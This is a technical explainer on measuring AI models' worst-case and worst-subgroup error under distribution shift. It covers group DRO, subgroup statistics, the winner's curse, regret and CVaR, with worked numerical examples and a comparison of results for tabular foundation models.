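# Measuring the worst-case and worst-subgroup performance of general-purpose AI models on unfamiliar inputs

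## What a worst-case score measures

Evaluators usually run an AI model on a collection of questions or images, score each output and report the mean. A worst-case score comes from the same kind of test but describes only the part on which the model does worst. That part can be a group of people, a kind of input, a single question, or one of several answers to the same question. A worst-case score matters most when the people and inputs in real use differ from those in the test, because the average depends on the proportions of each in the test.

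The gap between the two can be large even for current systems. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 configurations of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on 6,191 riddles. Native speakers from 62 communities wrote the riddles, with each community defined as the speakers of one language in one country. The best model solved 79.4% overall, but no model solved more than 22% of the riddles from either of two communities, the speakers of Lumasaba in Uganda and of Mongondow in Indonesia. Each community supplied about 100 riddles, so failing every riddle from one of them would lower a model's overall score by at most 1.6 points. Translating the riddles of five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap to communities with well-documented languages. Language alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, although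 translation can remove the clue that made a riddle solvable.

### Loss, average risk and shift

*Loss* measures how wrong a model is on one example. The simplest kind, 0/1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. The examples in a test set come from a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible pairing of an input with its correct answer, or label. The *expected loss*, also called the average risk, is the average loss over all these pairings, weighted by their probabilities. The average loss on a test set is an estimate of the expected loss.

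Take a model with two groups of users. Group A makes up 95% of the data and the model errs on 2% of its inputs. Group B makes up 5%, and there the model errs on 40%. The average error is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 3.9\%,$$

while the *worst-group error*, the highest error rate among the listed groups, is 40%. In a test of 1,000 examples, group B would produce 20 of the 39 mistakes from only 50 inputs. Now let group B grow to half of all users. Nothing about the model changes, yet its average error rises to 21%. For any share β of group B the average is 2% plus β times 38%, so every extra percentage point of group B adds 0.38 points of error.

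A change of this sort is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the mix of inputs and labels a model was trained or tested on and the mix it later receives. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version as a change of weights. The old data are a mixture of groups in proportions $\alpha_g$, the new data are a mixture of the same groups in proportions $\beta_g$, and the distribution inside each group stays the same. The 21% above depends on that last condition. If the newcomers to group B ask different things from earlier members, their error rate may not be 40%, and the old test results can't be used to estimate it. The paper also covers attributes with no training examples, where $\alpha_g$ is zero and $\beta_g$ is positive.

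Shifts in real use are not limited to changes of weight. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared pairs of language models on the same requests. One model was trained on requests like those in the test, and the other on requests from a different period, user group or region. The difference across periods was modest, with the mismatched model losing 44% of the comparisons and winning 37%. Across user groups and regions, it lost about 88% and won 2% or less. These were small open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the difference may not be the same for the largest systems.

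An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one from a distribution that differs from a stated reference, usually the training data. If a language model was trained on a large part of the internet, it is hard to say what lies outside that data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that contained essentially no spelling mistakes. A misspelled word was certainly OOD for that model, but would not be for a commercial chatbot.

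### The general form

All of this fits one formula. Write θ for the model, ℓ for the loss, and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the *shift set*, the collection of distributions one wants the model to cope with (papers also call it an uncertainty set). The worst-case loss is

$$R(\theta) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected loss when inputs x and labels y come from the distribution Q. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these expected losses exceeds. If there are finitely many distributions, it is the largest expected loss.

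The result depends on which distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ contains. If it contains only the test distribution, the formula gives the ordinary average. If it contains every conceivable distribution, any model that always gets a particular input wrong has a worst-case error of 100%, because one of those distributions consists of that input alone. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) warns that very general sets of shifts lead to implausible worst cases, and uses a narrower set, all possible mixtures of a fixed list of groups.

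For that set the supremum has a simple value. Let $R_g$ be the model's expected loss on group g, and let $q_g$ be the groups' shares in some future mixture. The shares are never negative and sum to one. The expected loss on the mixture is

$$\sum_g q_g R_g \;\le\; \max_g R_g,$$

since a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages. The bound is also reachable, by a mixture that consists of the worst group and nothing else. So the worst mixture and the worst group have the same loss. In the two-group example the answer is 40%, and whoever reports it has covered every future proportion of A to B without forecasting any of them. The price is some pessimism: an evaluator who knows that group B will never pass half of users can shrink the shift set accordingly and report 21%.

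The argument holds only for scores that average over examples, and some popular scores do not. *Balanced accuracy*, which Yang and colleagues report beside worst-group accuracy, is the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. Suppose a screening model serves two hospitals. At one, 90% of patients are sick, and the model catches 20% of the sick and clears all of the healthy. At the other, 90% are healthy, and it catches all of the sick and clears 20% of the healthy. Balanced accuracy is 60% at each hospital. If we pool equal numbers of patients from both, the model catches 28% of the sick and clears 28% of the healthy, so its balanced accuracy is 28%, far below its score at either hospital.

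A high loss on some group may also reflect the group more than the model. If the right answers for that group are close to random, every model will do badly. An alternative is to measure *regret*, the gap between a model's loss on a group and the loss of the best model for that group alone. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) studies both criteria for methods that compress data into a few dimensions, and proves that they generally lead to different solutions. Regret is a fairer way to judge the model, but the absolute error rate matters more to people in the group.

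### What the worst can range over

Evaluators mean at least five things by the worst case. The most familiar is the worst result among named groups, such as languages or age bands. A second is the worst result among all subpopulations above a certain size, named or not. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the highest average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The evaluator picks the attributes that may define a subpopulation, and adding attributes makes the result more conservative.

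An evaluator can also specify a set of distributions directly. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, imagine a diagnostic model moving to hospitals where doctors order tests at different rates. Their set of distributions lets test ordering vary and holds the patient population fixed.

For individual inputs, the measure is usually a probability, because a language model can answer the same query differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Its worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n sampled queries, which cannot fall as more queries are added. Finally, a score can take the worst of several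 answers to the same input. *Worst-at-k* is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over questions. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used it on 60 clinical cases, with ten answers to each.

The two-group example shows how far apart these numbers are. The model could produce its error rates in two ways. It might give the same answer to the same input every time, so that it always gets 3.9% of inputs wrong and the rest right. Or it might generate a new answer each time, with a 2% chance of error on every group A input and a 40% chance on every group B input.

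| Worst case over | Same answer every time | Fresh answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain average) | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Groups A and B | 40% | 40% |
| Mixtures with group B at most half | 21% | 21% |
| Any subpopulation of inputs with at least a 20% share | 19.5% | 11.5% |
| Single inputs | 100% | 40% |
| Five answers per input, averaged over inputs | 3.9% | 13.7% |

In the first column, the worst 20% subpopulation contains every input the model gets wrong, which is 3.9% of the data, and the rest are inputs it gets right. In the second column no input is worse than 40%, so the worst subpopulation is all of group B plus three times as many inputs from group A. The last row gives the chance that at least one of five answers is wrong. A model that gets the same inputs wrong every time has the same error rate there as on a single answer. The last row therefore measures repeatability,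 which is why *CARM* (2026) cautions against reading such a score as robustness to distribution shift.

The "worst-case error" of one model can therefore be anything from 3.9% to 100%, depending on how it is defined. A figure means almost nothing without the shift set, subpopulation size or number of answers used to compute it.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

Someone testing a classifier of bird photographs can at least list the kinds of input it will receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term *general-purpose* to models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission quotes, adds that others can build such a model into many different downstream products. The model's inputs therefore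 depend on products that other companies will design after the test, and on what their customers type. The safety report concludes that comprehensive testing before release is very difficult, and that existing benchmarks miss the risks of use in new domains.

Nobody can write down the full $\mathcal{Q}$ for a general-purpose model, so an evaluator computes the supremum over a subset of it. The result is a lower bound on the worst case over all of $\mathcal{Q}$. Adding a group to the subset can raise the worst-group error but never lower it.

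A worst-case language score depends on which languages and tasks are tested. The table in Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for users of its Claude models, covers 15 languages on a multilingual version of a standard knowledge exam. Yoruba comes last for every model, at 98.5% of the English score for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. These scores are reassuring, especially for the larger model, but they cover only 15 languages and one kind of exam, and Anthropic tells users to test any other language they need. The riddles of Nguyen and colleagues test a different task across a longer list of communities, and the worst result there is much worse. The two findings are compatible because they cover different sets of shifts.

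More statistical analysis of the same data will not close this gap. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an evaluator can reweight a single dataset to simulate changes in how often situations occur, but the dataset contains no evidence about situations that never occur in it. Their example is an intensive care model whose only test data come from an emergency department.

### Scoring a model and training one

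Much of the mathematics of worst cases comes from *distributionally robust optimisation*, a family of training methods that search for the model with the smallest worst-case loss. In evaluation, the model is fixed, as it would be for an outside reviewer, and the task is to find R(θ) for that model. Li and colleagues make this distinction explicit and point out that an evaluator can score a very large model however its developers trained it, whereas robust training at that scale is often too expensive.

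Average and worst-group accuracy also differ in experiments. Sagawa and colleagues trained image and text classifiers in the standard way, to minimise average loss. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, the model learned to rely on the background. It was essentially perfect on the training examples in every group, but on new test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst group. Training to minimise the worst group's loss instead did not reliably help. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits classified by hair colour, worst-group test accuracy stayed at 41.1%, because a model that already fits every training example has no errors left to correct in any group.

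Worst-group training helped when it was combined with a strong penalty on large model weights, which kept the model from memorising its examples. On Waterbirds, this combination reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while standard training with the same penalty reached 21.3%. Their average accuracies were 96.6% and 95.7%, so a buyer who compared averages would have seen almost no difference.

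Training a model for worst-case performance is not evidence that it will get a good worst-case score, and neither is a good worst-case result on the training data. The score has to come from examples the model has not seen, with enough of them in the worst group to measure its error rate reliably. This is hard when the group is rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the Waterbirds dataset show a waterbird on land.

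## Error on the worst of several named groups

An evaluator who can name the groups in advance estimates each group's loss $R_g$ from test examples and reports the highest. With $n_g$ test examples from group g and a loss of $\ell_i$ on example i, the worst-group error and its usual estimate are

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_g R_g, \qquad \hat R_{\text{worst}} = \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i .$$

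Many papers give accuracy instead, and their worst-group accuracy is 100% minus this error.

The measure predates today's language models and spread through research on *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, such as new hospitals, new camera traps and new users. One dataset contains 448,000 online comments, which a model must classify as toxic or not. A standard text classifier of the time labelled 92.2% of the comments correctly on average and 56.0% in the worst group.

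For satellite images, the suite used the lowest accuracy over five world regions, but for product reviews it used the accuracy of the user at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. With so many users, the single lowest accuracy would depend largely on chance.

### Building groups from attributes and labels

An *attribute* is any recorded property of an example, such as a patient's age or the background of a photograph. In Waterbirds, the background and the correct label together define four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird appear against the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 56 show waterbirds on land.

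The definition of a group should include the label because a shortcut fails only where attribute and label disagree. A model that relies on the background will classify nearly every land image correctly. If the evaluator grouped by background alone and kept the training proportions, a 40% error rate on waterbirds on land would add only 0.6 points to the error rate for land images.

When groups are split by label, however, worst-group accuracy can be high even if most of the cases a model flags are false positives. Each group's accuracy is the share of real positives, or of real negatives, that the model gets right, which doesn't depend on how common positives are. Suppose a screening model is right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones in every demographic group. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, but if 1% of patients are sick, only one in twelve of the patients it flags has the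 disease. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (precision is the share of flagged cases that are real).

The evaluator also has to decide how many examples of each group to include in the test. A Waterbirds test set with the training proportions would contain about 68 waterbirds on land among its 5,794 images, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 68 images has a margin of error of about 12 points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a test set that shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. The 97.3% average they report for their standard model weights the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training data. Other papers weight all groups equally, so average accuracies for the same model and test images can differ a good deal.

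Groups may also overlap. The toxicity task in WILDS has eight groups, each for comments that mention a particular identity, such as men, women or Muslims, and one comment can mention several. The maximum group error still bounds the error on every mixture of the groups, since this holds whether or not they overlap. But the worst-group score does not cover comments that mention none of the eight identities, because they belong to no group.

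### From one group's sample to the maximum

The error rate of a single group is an ordinary proportion with standard error $\sqrt{R_g(1-R_g)/n_g}$. With a true error rate of 10% and 100 examples, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points to either side. Narrowing that to 3 points on either side takes about 380 examples, all from the group itself. If the group makes up 1% of ordinary traffic, a random sample would need about 38,000 examples to include that many, so it is usually cheaper to recruit people or collect examples from the group directly.

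Rare outcomes make it harder to identify the worst group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts death in hospital, using the records of 212,140 patients. They measured its performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Two age groups shared the lowest AUC, 0.73. The 95% interval was 0.70 to 0.75 for patients aged 75 to 90, and 0.64 to 0.80 for those aged 18 to 30. The younger group had 24,638 patients in the full dataset, but only about 170 of them died. We can't tell from these data which of the two groups is worse.

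Reporting the maximum introduces a further error, which is systematic. Take 20 groups, each with a true error rate of 10% and 100 test examples. The number of mistakes in each group follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. Let F(k) be the probability that one group has at most k mistakes. All 20 groups have at most k mistakes with probability $F(k)^{20}$, so the expected maximum is

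$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g X_g\Big] = \sum_{k=0}^{99}\big(1 - F(k)^{20}\big) \approx 15.9 .$$

The evaluator will on average report a worst-group error of about 16% for a model whose true error rate is the same in all 20 groups. The highest observed rate will be 10% or lower in only about one test in 50,000. Each group's estimate is right on average, but taking the highest selects the group whose sample happened to be hardest. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) points out that ordinary confidence intervals for the selected group then no longer have their stated coverage.

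Suppose the evaluator in this example computes a 95% lower bound for each of the 20 groups and reports that some group has an error rate at least as high as the largest bound. The report is true only if none of the 20 bounds is too high, which has probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, rather than 95%. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they look for the patients who benefit most from a drug. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) gives the general formula for the coverage, $(1-\alpha)^m$, when m groups tie for the maximum and α is the error probability allowed for each bound.

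*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible beside the ordinary sampling error when one group clearly stands out, but shrinks only as fast as the sampling error, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, when several groups are tied or nearly tied. In the 20-group example, if 400 examples per group were tested instead of 100, the highest measured error would still average about 13%.

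The same bias affects other summaries of group differences. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and computed six summaries, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. A company that compared 15 age bands with 40 languages could therefore conclude that its model treats languages less equally than age bands, even if the true differences were the same.

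The *bootstrap* does not fix this either. It estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the examples already collected. A resampled group's error rate includes noise from both the original sample and the resampling, so its variance is almost twice that of the original estimate. In the 20-group example, the highest resampled error rate would average about 19%, even further from 10% than the original maximum. Lum and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups in a case with 100 groups and no true differences. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value, zero. When the team subtracted both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

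On a real dataset of incomes, the same correction removed a difference that had seemed certain between racial and age groups in how many high earners a classifier recognised. But the correction applies to the variance and does not give a corrected maximum.

### Correcting for the choice of the worst group

*Simultaneous intervals* hold for all groups at once with the stated probability, so they also cover whichever group turns out worst. The simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups. With 20 groups, each interval needs 99.75% confidence. For a group with 16 mistakes in 100, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 10% to 24%, and the simultaneous one from 8% to 30% (both by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions). *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (2023) applies this principle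 to drug trials. It builds a confidence band that covers every candidate subgroup, then selects the subgroup with the best lower bound, and the guarantee still holds after the selection.

The evaluator can also split the data, using one half to choose the group with the highest error and the other half to measure that group's error. Because the second half was not used to choose the group, its estimate of that group's error is unbiased. But the chosen group may not be the one with the highest true error. The table compares this method with the plain maximum, both in the example above and in a variant where one group has a true error of 20%. The figures are averages over many repetitions of the test.

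| | All 20 groups at 10% | One group at 20%, the rest at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True worst-group error | 10% | 20% |
| Highest observed error, 100 examples per group | 15.9% | 20.4% |
| Chosen on 50 examples per group, measured on the other 50 | 10.0% | 15.8% |

In the variant, the evaluator identifies the right group from 50 examples only about 58% of the time, and otherwise measures a group with an error of 10%. Splitting therefore understates the worst group's error in the case where the plain maximum is nearly right. The better method depends on whether one group stands out, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. A simultaneous interval is wider but valid in both columns.

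Some finer corrections use all the data. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) applies one that calculates the distribution of the winning estimate, given that it won. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of that distribution.

*Pooling* attacks the noise itself. It moves each group's estimate towards the estimates of similar groups, and small groups gain most from this. In its simplest form the estimate becomes

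$$\tilde R_g = \bar R + B\,(\hat R_g - \bar R), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over groups, τ² the variance of the true group errors and σ² the average sampling variance. If all groups truly have the same error, τ² is zero and every estimate moves to the average, which in the example removes the false worst group.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit a regression that predicts a group's score from its attributes. The regression includes extra terms for particular combinations of attributes, and a penalty keeps those terms small unless the data support them. On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, this method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group's score separately, especially for small groups.

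Pooling can, however, understate the error of the worst group. In the variant with one group at 20%, B is about 0.35, and a group observed at exactly 20% receives an estimate of about 14%. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* makes the general point that intervals from this kind of method have roughly the right coverage averaged over groups, but coverage can be much lower for a group far from the others, as the worst group often is. Pooled estimates are therefore good for a table of all groups but can be misleading for the worst group.

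### Which groups to list

Every result so far takes the list of groups as given, but the choice of groups can change the measured worst-group error. Suppose a model serves four equally sized groups, made up of young and old speakers of dialects A and B. It errs on 5% of inputs from young speakers of A and old speakers of B, and on 35% of inputs from the other two groups. The worst-group error is 20% if the groups are defined by age alone or dialect alone, but 35% if they are *intersections*, meaning groups defined by both attributes together. Herlihy and colleagues cite a real case, the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial gender classifiers had much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups.

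Splitting groups more finely can raise the true worst-group error but never lower it, and it leaves fewer examples in each group. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity in the data, eight have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Even if a model were right about all six Hispanic women over 80, its true error rate for this group could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

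Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category called "other". *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine, and it reports a confidence interval for every group's result. These are sensible defaults, but with a minimum size, the result is the worst error only among groups large enough to measure, and people with rare combinations of attributes are more likely to be left out. A report should list the omitted groups with their sizes, since an entry that shows six patients and no result is more informative than a merged category.

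Often nobody has recorded the attribute that defines the groups. Two of the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues collected have no group labels, and in another the smallest group has no training examples. An evaluator can substitute a proxy, such as guessing a user's region from the language of a message. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, each proxy group is a mixture of the true groups, so the worst error rate among the proxy groups is a lower bound on the worst among the true groups. For example, if the true error rates are 2% and 40%, a proxy group in which 70% of members belong to the worse group has an error rate of 28.6%.

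An imperfect proxy for group membership does less harm in training than in measurement. Sagawa and colleagues wanted a hair-colour classifier that worked equally well for men and women. For training, they replaced the recorded gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO on these groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with standard training. They could measure this only because they had the real attribute for the test images.

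Yang and colleagues found that when no group labels are available, choosing among trained models by their accuracy on the worst *class*, such as all images of waterbirds, worked surprisingly well. This method helps with choosing a model but doesn't estimate its worst-group error. Algorithms can also search a test set for unnamed groups on which a model fails, although their results need separate checking.

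### Noisy labels and excess error

A group can also score badly because its labels are unreliable. Suppose a model errs on 5% of group A's inputs in a yes-or-no task, and annotators have mislabelled 15% of that group's test examples at random. The measured error is then 18.5%, because it includes cases where the model is right and the label is wrong (14.25%) and cases where the model is wrong and the label is right (4.25%). If group B has perfect labels and a true error of 15%, group A will have the worst measured error even though the model is more accurate on it.

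Some outcomes are uncertain even when every label is correct. Pfohl and colleagues scored their hospital models by *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses. Deaths were 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 45 and 4.1% among those aged 75 to 90. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would give an expected loss of 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Ranking groups by raw loss would therefore mostly rank them by their risk of death. One of the training methods in the study subtracts this baseline from each group's loss.

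A more general response is to measure regret, which is the model's loss on a group minus the best achievable loss on that group (also called excess error or excess risk). Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two distributions of numbers. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model is a single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number.

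| Guess | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Worst loss | Regret on the first | Regret on the second | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The guess of 0.6 has the lower worst loss, although 0.3 is far better on the first distribution and barely worse on the second. Even the best possible guess would lose 0.25 on the second because a coin toss is unpredictable, and this noise dominates the comparison. Regret subtracts this unavoidable loss. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes this as removing the intrinsic difficulty of each distribution, so that what remains is more comparable.

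Agarwal and Zhang also show that regret can mislead. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 on one group and 0.9 on a second, model B has just over 0.5 and exactly 0.4, and model C has 0 and 1. Because C has no loss on the first group, A's regret there is 0.5 and B's is slightly higher. Minimizing the worst regret therefore selects A, despite its loss of 0.9 on the second group, whereas minimizing the worst-group loss selects B, which almost anyone would prefer.

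The best achievable loss is hard to find in practice, but there are partial ways to do it. Koh and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same test data, one of which was trained on similar data. Their task of detecting wheat heads in photographs from new countries shows why this is useful. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to pick out. A standard model scored 49.6% on the new countries, and a model whose training included some images from those countries scored 63.3%. At least 13.7 points of the shortfall therefore came from the training data rather than from denser wheat. The language-model study described earlier used the same idea when it compared pairs of models on the same requests.

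Pfohl and colleagues found the opposite for hospital records. Across five prediction tasks, they trained separate models for each group, balanced the training data and tried several kinds of DRO. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training on all patients together. This suggests that regret was small and that the weaker results in some groups reflected hard predictions or too little data. It doesn't prove it, because every alternative used the same records and the same kinds of model.

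Regret also adds no information for groups defined by the label. A model that always answers "waterbird" is never wrong on waterbirds on land, so the lowest possible error on that group is zero and regret equals the raw error. When regret is measured against the best existing model, it leaves out any failure that all models share. In the riddle test, the best model on either of the two hardest communities would have a regret of zero there, although native speakers can presumably solve many of the riddles that it fails. For a general-purpose model, it is therefore safer to report the raw error first and regret beside it.

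### Results for current models

The statistics above matter for the riddle test because its worst-group score is the lowest of 62 scores, each based on only about 100 riddles. A simultaneous interval around 22 correct answers in 100 has an upper limit of about 38%. Chance variation among the communities' scores therefore cannot explain the gap of more than 57 points between the lowest score and the best model's overall score, but it could easily explain the order of communities whose scores are a few points apart.

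Detecting small gaps, such as the one between Yoruba and English for the strongest model in Anthropic's table, requires far larger tests. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and each language has separate questions, a 1.5-point gap exceeds the usual margin of error only with about 3,000 questions per language. Translating the same questions into every language reduces the number needed, because hard questions then affect both scores.

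Large differences between groups have also persisted in a newer family, *tabular foundation models*. These are pretrained models that fill in a missing column of a table, such as whether a customer will default, after reading labelled rows as context. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested several in October 2026 and proved an identity for how a model's average loss changes when the mixture of groups does. Let $\pi^{\text{tr}}$ and $\pi^{\text{te}}$ be the groups' shares in training and in use. Then

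$$R^{\text{te}} - R^{\text{tr}} = d_{\text{TV}} \times (R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \times A .$$

The first factor is the size of the shift, $d_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_g|\pi^{\text{te}}_g - \pi^{\text{tr}}_g|$, which is the total share that moves from some groups to others. The second is the spread between the highest and lowest group loss. The third is the *alignment* A, which lies between −1 and 1. It is the difference between the average loss of the groups whose share grew and the average loss of the groups whose share shrank (the first minus the second), divided by the spread.

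Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users, with error rates of 5%, 15% and 45%. The average error is 12%. Then 20% of all users move from the first group to the second. The spread between the highest and lowest error rates is 40 points and the alignment is (15 − 5)/40 = 0.25, so the average error rises by 0.2 × 40 × 0.25 = 2 points, to 14%. If the same share had moved from the first group to the third, the alignment would have been 1 and the average error would have risen by 8 points. Someone who can limit the size of the shift but not its direction can use 8 points as an upper bound on the rise.

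The identity assumes, as before, that behaviour within each group stays the same. It also requires the true spread, which is usually smaller than the observed spread. In the case of 20 groups with the same true error, the lowest observed error averages 4.8% and the highest 15.9%, an observed spread of 11 points.

Kim and colleagues then measured how much accuracy can differ between groups when the training rows are imbalanced. In a simulation with four groups, two groups each made up 45% of the training rows and two each made up 5%, while the test rows were balanced. TabPFN-3, a leading model of this kind, had a mean accuracy of about 66% over the groups and about 31% on the worst. The model predicts by weighting the labelled rows it is given, and these weights explain the low accuracy on the worst group. The median weight on rows from the test row's own group was 0.97 for large groups but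 only 0.23 for small ones, so predictions for small groups came mostly from other groups' rows.

The pattern was the same on five public datasets about incomes, bank marketing, loan defaults, online shopping and taxi trips. The team paired each binary attribute with the label to form four groups, took the lowest group accuracy, and averaged these minima over attributes and datasets. The lowest accuracy across all groups cannot be higher than the averages in the last column.

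| Model | Mean over groups | Worst of four groups, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| EXAONE Tabular | 73.7% | 47.7% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabFM | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| Causilo | 74.0% | 48.6% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% |
| TabPFN-3 after group DRO on estimated groups | 79.3% | 72.6% |

The pretrained models are within one point of each other on the mean and within two on the worst group, and they improve on the older method by only a few points. The last row shows that a higher worst-group figure was possible on the same data. Kim and colleagues retrained 0.016% of TabPFN-3's parameters, using groups that an algorithm had estimated from the training rows, and the worst-group figure rose by almost 25 points. Some of this gain may come from predicting the rarer label more often, which can raise the worst-group figure when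 the label defines the groups.

When the team repeated the exercise on census income data from three US states, the same method raised worst-group accuracy in Arizona and Michigan but lowered it in Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9%.

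## The worst subpopulation of a given size

Worst-group error covers only the groups the evaluator lists, and nobody can list every combination of attributes in advance. With Li and colleagues' measure, the evaluator chooses attributes, such as age and region, and a minimum group size α, as a share of the data, but doesn't have to list the groups.

### The worst α share of the data

Write Z for the chosen attributes and P for the distribution of the data. The *conditional loss*

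$$\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y)) \mid Z\big]$$

is the model's expected loss on inputs with a given value of Z, for example on all 70-year-olds in one region. A subpopulation is any distribution Q over values of Z that makes up a share of at least α of the data:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \{\,Q : P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q'\,\}.$$

Here Q' describes everyone outside the subpopulation. The *worst-subpopulation loss* is

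$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)].$$

Suppose Z has ten possible values, or cells, each with 10% of the data. The conditional loss is 0.05 in four cells, 0.10 in three, and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 in the remaining three. The mean loss is 0.15. With α = 0.2, the worst subpopulation consists of the two worst cells, and its loss is 0.40. A subpopulation can also contain part of a cell. With α = 0.25, the worst subpopulation consists of the two worst cells and half of the third-worst, and its loss is 0.36.

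| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | $W_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Five worst cells | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | Four worst cells | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | Two worst cells | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | The worst cell | 0.50 |

The worst subpopulation consists of the inputs with the highest conditional loss, so $W_\alpha$ is the mean of μ(Z) over the worst α share of inputs. In finance this tail average is called *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), and investors use it to describe the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of outcomes.

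Nobody can search through all the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ one by one, but an equivalent formula needs only a search over a single number η:

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

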